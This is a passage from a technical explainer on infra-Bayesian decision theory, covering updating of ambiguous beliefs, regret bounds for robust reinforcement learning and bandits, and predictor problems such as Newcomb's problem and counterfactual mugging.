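where "f on L, g elsewhere" means the payoffs f if L happens and g if it does not. Only the first term depends on f, and that term is the score that the corresponding plan had in advance. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options exactly as it ranked the plans that led to them. In the urn, the formula subtracts 0 and divides by 1, so the scores in the table are already final.

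Bayes' rule is the special case of a single measure. If H contains only the probability distribution p, the excluded states contribute the same amount to every term, and this amount cancels. The formula reduces to

E_{H|L}(f) = [ Σ over s in L of p(s) f(s) ] / p(L)

which is the ordinary conditional expectation. The payoffs g have disappeared, so a Bayesian can safely forget about branches that did not happen. With several measures, the amount differs from one to the next, and g can affect which of them is the worst.

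### Weights that measure what is at stake

In the general formula, the denominator replaces the probability of the evidence. It is the difference between the agent's score with the best possible payoff if L happens and its score with the worst, with the payoffs elsewhere fixed. If this difference is 0, the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero. For example, suppose only a black ball can pay anything and the agent learns that the ball is black. In the worst case the urn held no black balls, so nothing the agent does now can change its original score.

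An agent with prior weights on several laws multiplies each weight by that law's denominator and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the amount at stake in place of the likelihood. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two laws, one that leaves the proportion of black and yellow balls open and one under which the urn holds 30 balls of each colour. If yellow pays 1, "not yellow" has a denominator of 1 under the first law and 2/3 under the second, so the first law's weight rises to 0.6 and the second's falls to 0.4. If yellow pays 0, the denominators are 1/3 and 2/3, so the first law's weight falls to 1/3 and the second's rises to 2/3.

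These weights are therefore not degrees of belief in the usual sense. However, if g stays the same, updating on two pieces of evidence one after the other, in either order, has the same effect as updating on both at once. A law under which the agent's choice no longer makes a difference gets a weight of 0, so the decision depends only on the remaining laws.

### Payoffs the agent can no longer receive

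A drawback of the infra-Bayesian repair is that choices depend on payoffs in branches that did not happen. If yellow pays 0, the excluded branch was worth nothing, so the update stores nothing for it. Before rescaling, red scores 1/3 and black scores 0, so the agent bets on red. More generally, if yellow pays y, the plan to bet on black guarantees 2y/3 and the plan to bet on red guarantees 1/3, so the agent bets on black if y is above 1/2 and on red if it is below. Two agents with the same initial beliefs, evidence and options can therefore make opposite bets if their payoffs for yellow differ, even though yellow has been ruled out.

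Hanany and Klibanoff's version of the example shows that no rule can avoid this and keep both plans. The best plan is black when yellow pays 1 and red when yellow pays 0. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the remaining payoffs are the same in both problems, so a rule that ignores yellow's payoff must make the same choice in both and break one of the plans. An agent that uses such a rule must give up either dynamic consistency or, as the rectangular agent does, Ellsberg's preferences at the start.

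Whether the drawback is too great depends on what the guarantee is for. Over many draws from such urns, an agent that sticks to black collects 2/3 of a point per draw on average, whatever the urns contain. An agent that always switches to red might collect only 1/3, which is a good reason to prefer sticking to black. But on a particular draw where the ball is not yellow, the urn may contain no black balls, in which case the consistent agent is certain to lose its bet. Someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should count will not accept the yellow balls, which have been ruled out, as a reason to make that bet.

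The agent also faces a practical difficulty because it needs to know what its policy would have earned in every branch that the evidence excluded. Aryal and colleagues handle this with a return function that assigns a value to each entire history, including those that can no longer occur.

### Why a plain set of distributions is not enough

Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no updating rule can preserve all of the agent's earlier rankings if it drops the constants and only changes the set of distributions after the news. The urn can show this with three bets that all pay nothing on red and 1/2 on yellow, but pay 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively on black. Before the news, the first bet guarantees 0 and the other two both guarantee 1/3. The third guarantees only 1/3 because in its worst case there are no black balls and the yellow balls pay 1/2.

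With a plain set of probability distributions over red and black, each bet's score would be its prize times the lowest probability of black. The three bets would all tie if that probability were 0 and all differ if it were positive, and neither result matches the earlier ranking. The infra-Bayesian update reproduces that ranking because the stored constant is highest for the distributions that make black least likely.

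Hanany and Klibanoff instead require only that the chosen plan remain the best available. Their most cautious rule discards just enough distributions to achieve this, then applies Bayes' rule to the rest. If yellow pays 1, the rule keeps the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red. After the news, the worst-case expected payoff is 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent bets on black. If yellow pays 0, the rule keeps the distributions under which red is at least as likely as black, and the agent bets on red.

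With only two options, a single distribution with even odds would support both plans. Suppose the agent can also choose to receive 0.6 if the ball is red or black, and the same as before if it is yellow. The best plans do not change, but black is now the best choice in the first problem only if its probability is at least 0.6, and the same is true of red in the second. No distribution satisfies both requirements, so the agent cannot use the same beliefs in both problems.

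They also proved that such a rule must depend on the available options as well as the evidence and the chosen plan. The infra-Bayesian update needs less information, since the payoffs in the excluded branch are enough, but it produces a more complicated object than a set of distributions.

### The rule from 1993

Economists had published an equivalent way of updating 27 years before the first infra-Bayesian posts appeared. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defined update rules for ambiguity-averse preferences, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) describes the central idea. To compare two acts after learning L, the agent imagines that both would have had the same outcome h if L had not happened, and asks which of these completed acts it preferred before learning L. Each h gives a different rule unless the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's sure-thing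 principle, which makes the choice of h irrelevant. If h is the payoff g from the excluded branch, the comparison is the same as in the infra-Bayesian formula.

Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the best possible prize, which they considered suitably pessimistic because the agent is then disappointed that L happened. This leads to *maximum likelihood updating*, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the urn, "not yellow" is most likely if there are no yellow balls, so black gets a probability of 2/3 and red 1/3. These equal the infra-Bayesian scores when yellow pays 1, the best prize. But an agent using maximum likelihood updating also bets on black when yellow pays 0, even though its plan was to bet on red.

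Pires defends applying Bayes' rule to every distribution, arguing that a cautious agent should keep each distribution until it is sure that the distribution is wrong. Under her key axiom, if an act is worth exactly y once L has happened, then a plan that follows the act when L happens and pays y otherwise should be worth y in advance. A bet on red satisfies this axiom, since it is worth 1/3 after L, and a plan that pays 1 on red and 1/3 on yellow is worth 1/3 in advance. The axiom applies only when the payoff outside L equals the act's value after L, so it does not prevent the reversal when yellow pays 1.

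In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule. She said they had expressed it as orderings over policies, and that she and Appel added the description in terms of a-measures. Kosoy and Appel also added an equivalent description in which an infradistribution is a function that assigns a score to every possible list of payoffs. The score never falls when payoffs rise, and a mixture of two lists scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. For an ordinary probability distribution, these last two quantities are equal. Many constructions from probability theory carry over directly in this form.

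Kosoy has also written that she is not sure a good update rule was necessary for the theory's guarantees, and that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. An agent can choose a policy at the start and follow it without ever updating, and a regret bound applies to the policy however the agent computes it. An update rule is useful because it lets the agent postpone part of the planning until it knows which branch it is in.

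Economists have continued to propose alternatives. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (2018) proposes a rule that keeps backward induction and ignores the excluded branches, but its agents may care when they receive information, even if they cannot act on it. Hill (2022) developed a more general rule that includes maximum likelihood updating and conditioning every distribution as special cases.

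### Why robust planners rarely meet the problem

Designers of robust MDPs usually specify the ambiguity sets one step at a time, which makes the full set rectangular from the start. Epstein and Schneider showed that any one-step sets generate exactly one rectangular set of distributions over whole histories. In one of their examples, a number rises or falls by 1 in each period, and the probability of a rise can be anywhere in a fixed interval around 1/2, whatever happened before. An agent that plans backwards from the end with these intervals will later want to follow its plan.

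The robust Bellman equation is a backward calculation of the same kind. In the tiger example, nature has the same range of extinction probabilities every year, so the planner has no reason to change its plan after five years of survival. The one-step sets can also depend on past data without causing a reversal, as long as the planner accounts for that dependence from the start. Epstein and Schneider describe a model in which unexpectedly large forecast errors widen the next period's interval.

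The difficulty returns when a designer defines one uncertainty set over whole histories. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent did this when they brought robust control theory into economics, using a single relative-entropy ball around a reference model of the entire future. The ball limits nature's total distortion of the model, so more distortion in one branch leaves less for the others, and the set is not rectangular.

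Their update depends on the agent's plan. It takes the worst-case model for the optimal plan, measures how far that model departs from the reference in the branch that happened, and uses the result as the new radius. The optimal plan then remains optimal, but the ranking of other plans can change. Epstein and Schneider suggest putting an entropy ball around each one-step distribution instead, as robust MDPs with KL balls do.

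An infra-Bayesian agent usually cannot rely on rectangularity to keep its updates consistent with earlier plans, because hidden states and priors over several laws generally produce sets that are not rectangular. The agent's observations at one step then limit what nature can do at later steps. Making the set rectangular would remove those limits, and the agent could then learn much less from experience.

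## Learning by acting when no hypothesis is exactly true

Regret bounds limit how much reward an agent loses while it learns which laws hold, which an update rule alone does not do. Most of these bounds assume realizability. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes two common ways to relax this assumption. The first adds to the bound a penalty that grows with the distance between the true environment and the learner's models. This usually requires a model that is approximately right in every state, but realistic approximations tend to fail outside the situations they were made for. The second lets the environment change adversarially between episodes, which often makes learning impractically slow. Appel and Kosoy instead use set-valued hypotheses, each of which is true as long as nature's choices stay within its sets.

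### Learning from a nominal model

Robust reinforcement learning also works with sets, but most of it assumes that the ambiguity set is a ball around a nominal model and that the training data come from that model. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions. The assumptions suit a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a factory. Under them, the agent has to learn only the centre of the ball, because the designer supplies the radius, and the agent never faces the adversary during training.

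Recent work on online robust learning, in which the agent gathers its own data, often keeps both assumptions. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) let the agent explore an unknown environment, but that environment is still the nominal one. They define regret as the sum of the gaps between each policy's worst-case value and the best achievable worst-case value, so the rewards the agent earns during training do not count. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a chi-squared ball of radius σ, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best robust one after about H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² steps of experience. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

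Nominal data may not include the states where robustness matters most. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example in which nature can move the players to a bad state that never occurs in training, so no algorithm can learn how to act there. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by using KL and chi-squared balls, which exclude any next state that has zero probability under the nominal model.

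A household robot that learns on the job has no such centre to start from. Fixed probabilities may describe how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the people in the house can only be described by a set of probability distributions, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot did before. The robot has to learn this set from data its unpredictable environment produces.

### An early exception

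Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, had already studied an agent that learns while the adversary is active. Their agent knows the ambiguity set for every state-action pair but not which pairs are adversarial. The adversary can pick a different distribution from the set on every visit to an adversarial pair, while all other pairs have fixed but unknown transition probabilities.

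Treating every pair as adversarial would be too cautious, but treating every pair as ordinary can also go wrong. In a version of their example with illustrative numbers, a safe action earns 0.5 per step. A second action leads to state X, from which nature can send the agent either to a good region that earns 0.6 per step or to state Y. A third action leads straight to Y, from which nature can send the agent either to a good region or to a bad one that earns 0.25. At first, the agent uses the second and third actions for equal lengths of time, and nature always sends it to a good region, so it earns 0.6. The agent then uses the second action for one more period of the same length, but nature now sends it through Y to the bad region.

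The agent's average is now (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.483, which is less than the safe action would have earned. But an ordinary learner values Y at the average of 0.6 and 0.25, which is 0.425, and X at the average of 0.6 and 0.425, which is about 0.513, so it still prefers the second action to the safe one. The estimate is too high because the learner assumes that what follows Y does not depend on how it reached Y, so the good results of the third action raise its estimate of the second.

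Lim and colleagues' algorithm starts by treating every state-action pair as ordinary. For each pair, it compares the values it predicted for the next states with the values of the states it reached. If the total shortfall is larger than chance would explain, it marks the pair as adversarial and from then on plans for the worst distribution in the known set. An adversarial pair can pass this test if it leads to good enough states, but this does no harm. Lim and colleagues measure regret against a robust planner that knew from the start which pairs were adversarial. After m episodes of H steps, the regret is of order SH^(3/2)√(Am), which is as good as the bound for the ordinary learner on which they based the algorithm.

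### Maximin regret

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced a learning problem in which the agent does not know the sets either. A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice among actions, such as the bird's levers. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a, which makes it a law for a single round. In each round the agent picks an action, nature picks a distribution from M(a), and the agent sees an outcome o from that distribution and receives a known reward r(a, o). Nature's choice can depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. If f_M(a) is the worst expected reward of action a over the set M(a), the *maximin regret* over T rounds is

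R(M, T) = max over nature's strategies allowed by M of { T · max over a of f_M(a) − E[ Σₜ r(aₜ, oₜ) ] }

The first term in the braces is the reward an agent could guarantee if it knew M but not nature's choices, and the second is the reward the learner earns. A learner succeeds if, for every M in its hypothesis class, R(M, T) grows more slowly than T, since its average loss per round then goes to zero.

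This benchmark can be modest for a single law M, because the environment may be much more favourable than M requires. Suppose a law guarantees that a lever releases a seed at least 60 percent of the time, but the lever actually does so 90 percent of the time. Under this law alone, the agent has no regret if it collects 0.6 seeds per round. If the class also contains a law that guarantees 90 percent, that law is true too, and low regret under it requires about 0.9 seeds per round. An agent with low regret under every law in its class therefore earns, on average, about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees, or more. It might still fail to exploit favourable behaviour of the environment that no law in the class describes.

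### Why the best policy in hindsight is too strict a benchmark

Research on adversarial environments more often compares the agent with the best policy in hindsight, the fixed policy that would have earned the most against what the environment did. This benchmark is achievable if only the losses are adversarial. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems whose regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, even though the agent must learn the transition probabilities.

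If nature also controls the transitions, the benchmark can be out of reach. Tian, Wang and colleagues proved this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) for *Markov games*, in which the actions of two players jointly determine the rewards and the next state. The agent cannot see its opponent's actions. Their hard case works like a combination lock. In each of H steps, the agent is in one of two states and has two actions, and a secret code determines which action is correct in each state. The agent gets a high reward at the end only if every choice was correct. The opponent scrambles the states in every episode, so they look like coin tosses whether or not the agent has chosen correctly so far. The agent therefore gets no useful feedback before the end and has to search about 2ᴴ combinations.

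The best policy in hindsight uses the right code from the first episode, so over T episodes the agent's regret against it is at least of the order of √(2ᴴT) or T, whichever is smaller. With 30 steps, 2ᴴ is about a billion, so regret can grow in proportion to T for roughly the first billion episodes. This failure does not add to the agent's maximin regret, because the opponent could have withheld the high reward every time.

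An opponent that follows one fixed policy can also cause this difficulty. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves an exponential lower bound for such an opponent, even when the learner can see its actions. The policy can depend on the history of the episode, so the opponent can act as a hidden state. The problem is easier when nature controls only a few steps. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) presents an algorithm that depends exponentially on the number of adversarial steps instead of the length of the episode, though its running time is not polynomial.

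Low maximin regret can also be unattainable. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) covers games in which each player gets only partial information about the state. In these games, the learner's regret against the maximin value can be exponentially large even when the opponent follows one fixed policy that the learner knows. This seriously limits infra-Bayesian agents, whose laws often involve hidden states.

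### Choosing actions that test the laws

Appel and Kosoy adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC) of Dylan Foster and colleagues, a measure from ordinary learning theory, to find out when low maximin regret is possible. The DEC rests on the idea that a good action should either earn nearly the best possible reward or help tell the hypotheses apart. It measures how much regret remains when the agent balances these aims as well as it can.

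Suppose the agent has a forecast F(a), a single distribution over the outcomes of each action. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is

D²(P, Q) = ½ Σ ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )²

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The distance from the forecast to a law is the distance from F(a) to the nearest member of M(a). A law that permits the forecast is therefore at distance 0, however much else it permits, because data that match the forecast could never refute it.

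The robust version of the DEC is then

DEC(ε) = min over p of max over μ of { E[ max f_M − r_F(a) ] : E[ D²(F(a), M(a)) ] ≤ ε² }

where p is the agent's distribution over actions and r_F(a) is the reward that the forecast predicts for a. The adversary assigns weights μ to the laws, and both expectations use these weights together with p. The constraint keeps the adversary to laws that the agent's actions would barely distinguish from the forecast. The weights may sum to less than 1, so a law at twice the permitted distance still counts at half weight. Appel and Kosoy needed this soft cutoff because they could not guarantee low regret for laws beyond a hard one.

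For example, suppose the forecast is that each of two levers releases a seed half of the time. One law guarantees at least 60 percent for the left lever and leaves the right one unrestricted, and another guarantees at least 60 percent for the right lever and leaves the left one unrestricted. Either law guarantees 0.1 seeds more than the forecast predicts. The squared distance between 50 and 60 percent is about 0.005, so if the agent tries each lever half of the time, the expected squared distance to each law is about 0.0025. If ε² is 0.001, the adversary's weights can sum to at most 0.4, and the DEC is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the agent always used the left lever, it would never test the law about the right one, so the adversary could give that law full weight, for a regret of 0.1.

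The *Estimations to Decisions* algorithm uses this calculation to choose actions. In each round, an estimator supplies a forecast, and the algorithm draws an action from the distribution p that minimizes the worst case in the DEC. It also drops any law whose accumulated distance from the forecasts exceeds a limit β, which a true law does with probability at most δ. With ε² = β/T, Appel and Kosoy proved that

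R(M, T) ≤ 2T · DEC(ε) + α + 2Tδ

where α limits how much the forecasts overestimate the rewards in total. If the DEC shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term is of order √(βT).

They also proved a partial converse. If the DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below any power of T with an exponent less than 1. Between these cases, the upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, if the DEC shrinks as √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4), not counting the estimator's errors, while the lower bound grows only as √T.

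### A betting market for forecasts

The algorithm still needs good forecasts of an environment that may change at any time. A simple average of past outcomes can overestimate rewards by an amount proportional to T. Appel and Kosoy's estimator instead works like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever that forecast is inconsistent with the law.

Suppose the market gives a seed a probability of 0.5, and a law requires at least 0.6. The law's bettor takes the nearest permitted distribution, which is 0.6, and multiplies its wealth by

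√( 0.6/0.5 ) + 0.005 ≈ 1.10 if a seed appears

√( 0.4/0.5 ) + 0.005 ≈ 0.90 if none does

The added 0.005 is the squared distance between the two distributions, and it makes the bet fair if the market's probability is correct. If the true probability is 0.6, the bettor's wealth grows by about 1.5 percent per round in the long run. With 100 laws, each of these bettors starts with 1/200 of the total wealth, so at that rate this one would hold all of it after about 350 rounds.

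That cannot happen, because the market sets its forecast so that the bettors' gains and losses cancel out whatever the outcome. It does this by choosing the forecast with the smallest wealth-weighted distance from the laws, with an adjustment for one special bettor described below. The forecast has to move towards a true law before that law's bettor can take all the wealth. If there are N laws, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared distance between the forecasts and a true law is at most log(2N/δ), however many rounds there are. For 100 laws and δ = 0.01, the limit is 9.9. Ordinary Bayesian updating has a similar bound.

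When laws are sets of distributions, a forecast can agree with a true law and still be too optimistic. If a law guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 and the true average is 0.8, a constant forecast of 0.9 never conflicts with the law. The special bettor is a pessimist who profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecast. The pessimist's winnings are also limited by the total wealth, so the total overestimate grows only as √T.

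The market needs a finite number of bettors, but many classes contain infinitely many laws. Appel and Kosoy cover such a class with finitely many representative laws and enlarge each one until it contains every law near it, so one of the enlarged laws is exactly true. Single distributions cannot be enlarged this way, so they can only approximate the truth.

### Bounds for episodic robust MDPs

The same method applies to a robust MDP if each episode counts as one round. The agent's "action" is then a policy for the whole episode, and the outcome is everything that happens in it. The class of all robust MDPs is too large for the market to handle, so Appel and Kosoy replace each of them with a much simpler law. For every state and step, the simpler law restricts only one recommended action, which must satisfy

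E[ r + f(s′) ] ≥ c

for some function f of the next state and some constant c. Every robust MDP implies such a law. Let the recommended action be the best one, f(s′) the value that the agent can guarantee from the next state, and c the value that it can guarantee from the current state. The condition then follows from the robust Bellman equation. The agent can earn the guaranteed value without learning anything else about the sets. After T episodes, its regret is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors.

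The earlier algorithm by Tian and colleagues has a regret of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). It cannot estimate the transition probabilities, because it does not see the opponent's actions. Instead, it stores a value estimate for each state and step and treats the choice of action there as a separate adversarial bandit problem. Since the opponent may change its behaviour, the algorithm gives more weight to recent episodes, to a degree set by a parameter G. Its regret is then at most of order

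√( G·H⁵SAT ) + HT/G

plus a term that does not depend on T. A larger G makes the estimates noisier but also quicker to follow the opponent, and the best compromise leads to the T^(2/3) rate.

Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, while Appel and Kosoy limit the expected total for an episode to about 1. On a common scale, Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is 50 million episodes, at which point both bounds permit an average loss of about a tenth of the maximum reward per episode. With 100 states, it is 500 trillion episodes. Without rescaling, the formulas would cross at S⁷A/H⁶, or only 50 episodes in the first example, but Tian's formula holds in this form only from H³SA episodes, or 50,000. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, but they suggest that the better rate matters only for very small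 problems or very long runs.

The two results also use different benchmarks. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that Appel and Kosoy's bound does not carry over to Tian's game, in which both players act at the same time. In Appel and Kosoy's robust MDPs, nature sees the agent's action first, so the agent can guarantee less. In the earlier urn bets, an agent that tossed a coin to choose between black and yellow could guarantee 1/3 of a point, but 0 if nature saw its choice first. An agent that always loses such bets would therefore have a regret of 1/3 per round by Tian's benchmark and none by Appel and Kosoy's.

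The same paper proposes a stricter benchmark for Tian's game, the value the agent could guarantee if the opponent were limited, in each state, to the policies it actually used there. If the opponent never changes its policy, this equals the value of the best policy in hindsight. The regret of the paper's algorithm grows as √T against such an opponent and as T^(2/3) in the worst case. The algorithm adapts to how much the opponent varies without knowing this in advance.

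In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) then achieved a √T rate for Tian's game against every opponent and showed why a method of the earlier kind does no better than T^(2/3). Suppose the loss at a state is 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average at the end is only 0.01. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimates of this loss that the agent uses at the previous step add up to less than 100, while the real losses add up to 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would reduce this lag, but the agent would then have to keep relearning small differences between actions. Their new algorithm avoids this tradeoff by maintaining many complete tables of predicted losses and testing whether the predictions for successive steps are consistent with each other.

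The table puts the bounds on a common scale, with a total reward of at most about 1 per episode and S states at each step. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Does nature see the action first? | Regret after T episodes | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | No | H(SAT²)^(1/3) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | Yes | H√(S³AT) | No |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | No | From √T to T^(2/3), depending on the opponent | Yes |
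| Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | No | H^(3/2)·S√(AT) | No |

### Learners that run in polynomial time

The November algorithm may have to store up to (HT + 1)ⁿ tables, where n is the total number of states across all steps. For a game with five steps, two states per step and 2,000 episodes, that is about 10⁴⁰ tables. Appel and Kosoy's method is also impractical, and they asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a √T rate for robust MDPs. That question does not appear to have been settled. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed the corresponding problem for Tian's game as open. An efficient √T method exists for agents that can see the opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural in the real world, where "nature" stands for whatever the agent cannot model.

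There has been more progress on bandits. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret for one class of *linear robust bandits*. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, and the reward is a linear function of both. A law consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, if outcomes are points in a disc, a law might fix the average horizontal position as a linear function of the action and leave the vertical position to nature.

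The bound gets worse if a law can confine the outcome to a line that barely touches the disc. In a disc of radius 1, if the horizontal position is 1, the vertical position must be 0, but if the horizontal position is 0.99, nature can choose any vertical position between -0.14 and 0.14. A small error about the law can then cause a much larger error about the worst case. Kosoy and Pathak therefore assume a minimum angle between the solutions of the equations and the edge of the ball.

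Their algorithm keeps a record of the combinations of action and average outcome that it has seen. A penalty q(x, y) measures how unfamiliar a new combination is. The algorithm picks the action with the highest score

U(x) = min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ·q(x, y) ]

Taking the minimum protects the algorithm against bad outcomes that have proved possible. The penalty makes it optimistic about other outcomes, because an unfamiliar outcome can lower the score only if its reward is very bad. The algorithm repeats the chosen action and tracks the average outcome ȳ. Once n·q(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where n is the number of repetitions, it stops, adds the new combination to its record, and chooses again.

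Each such block of rounds adds at most about λ + n/λ to the regret, and the record can grow enough to end a block only about log T times. The total regret is therefore at most about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T makes this of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier version with fixed-length blocks achieved only T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement after the authors gave it their notes.

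Choosing the action means maximizing a minimum, which is often hard to compute. Here, duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, as it did for divergence balls, leaving a single maximization with quadratic constraints. A known algorithm solves this in polynomial time because the number of constraints is fixed.

Kosoy and Pathak proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (such as the set of all probability distributions over a list of results) instead of a ball. It also becomes NP-hard if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations may contain products of the action, the outcome and the unknown parameters. Kosoy's original class of linear bandits is broader than the class that can be solved efficiently. Appel and Kosoy had already improved the regret bound for the broader class, so that the bound grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters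 instead of its square, but they did not provide an efficient algorithm.

In all of these cases, planning is hard even for an agent that knows the law, as it is for robust MDPs without rectangularity. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. An efficient learner for robust MDPs would therefore need more than the fast planning that rectangular sets allow.

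## Environments that react to the agent's policy

In the robust MDPs and games described so far, nature responds to what the agent has done, but other people and machines also respond to what they expect it to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a company tested careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers would not know which style to expect, and careful driving would probably do better. Once people know that the cars always drive carefully, they may cut in front of them more often, which lengthens trips and removes some of the safety benefit. The result of a careful manoeuvre therefore depends on the car's whole policy.

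On the AXRP podcast, Kosoy described environments that react to the agent's policy as a special case of worlds too complex to model, where the agent's hypotheses have to leave the predictor's behaviour unspecified.

### Why a robust MDP cannot express a predictor

A robust MDP assigns an ambiguity set P(s, a) to each state-action pair. Nature's choice from this set may depend on the whole history, but the set is the same for every policy.

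In the game *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor, conventionally called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. An agent whose policy is to pay gains (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average, and an agent that refuses gains nothing. The payment on tails depends on what the policy prescribes on heads, a state the agent does not visit in that round. A robust MDP leaves out this dependence because it has only one uncertainty set for the tails state, whatever the policy prescribes on heads. If this set allows both $10,000 and nothing, the worst case on tails is always zero, so paying on heads appears only to lose money and the agent refuses.

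*Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known puzzle of this kind. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor Omega has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, recommends two-boxing, because the contents are fixed and taking the transparent box as well always adds $1,000. But when Omega predicts correctly, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get only $1,000.

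Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP can represent Newcomb's problem if Omega foresees the action itself and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. In that MDP, one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. This approach does not work for counterfactual mugging, where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in another branch, or for a predictor that knows only the probabilities with which the agent chooses.

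### The Nirvana trick

Suppose the designer doesn't build in the link between action and contents, and instead lets nature choose the prediction.

| Agent's choice | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case | Worst case if a wrong prediction is worth infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

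Under plain maximin the agent two-boxes, because in the worst case Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing and a one-boxer gets nothing. The original infra-Bayesian series removes this possibility with the *Nirvana trick*, which *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* sets out formally. The designer writes down one environment for each policy, with that policy built in as Omega's prediction. If the agent departs from the built-in policy, the history ends in an observation called "Nirvana", which carries infinite reward. Nature minimizes the agent's reward, so it always picks the environment whose prediction is correct. The minimum for one-boxing is then $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes.

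Each of these environments reacts only to actions, so together they generate a law in the usual way. Omega is never wrong, so the agent never sees anything that conflicts with the assumption about Nirvana.

One reader objected that the trick is a sleight of hand. The designer decides which combinations of choice and prediction are impossible and gives them infinite value, so the minimum never selects them. On this view, the designer could simply exclude them by hand, and the theory adds nothing to the solution beyond what the designer put in.

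A theorem in the same post partly supports the reader's view. For a large class of hypotheses, one can delete every outcome that includes Nirvana, keep only a map from policies to sets of outcomes, and rank all policies exactly as before. In Newcomb's problem, this map sends one-boxing to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. For these hypotheses, excluding the impossible cases by hand is therefore mathematically equivalent to using the Nirvana trick. The theorem also works in reverse, so one can add Nirvana back to describe a hypothesis as a set of ordinary environments.

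### Contradictions instead of infinite rewards

Kosoy replied that a later formulation needs no infinite reward. When an action contradicts the prediction, the set of possible next states is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so the infinite value that once looked arbitrary follows from treating such a contradiction as impossible.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* works this out with losses between 0 and 1. The hidden state of the environment consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far in the current round. At the start of a round, nature may pick any policy as the prediction. As long as the agent's actions match the prediction, the rules of the game determine the probability of the next observation. If an action doesn't match, the probability of that branch disappears, and the remaining probabilities sum to less than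 1. Missing probability adds no loss, so contradicting the prediction counts as the best possible outcome instead of an infinitely good one.

In counterfactual mugging, let the loss be 0 for gaining $10,000, 1 for losing $100 and 0.990 for breaking even.

| Policy on heads | Loss if Omega predicted paying | Loss if Omega predicted refusing | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.500 | 0 + ½ × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.500 |
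| Refuse | 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 0.990 + ½ × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

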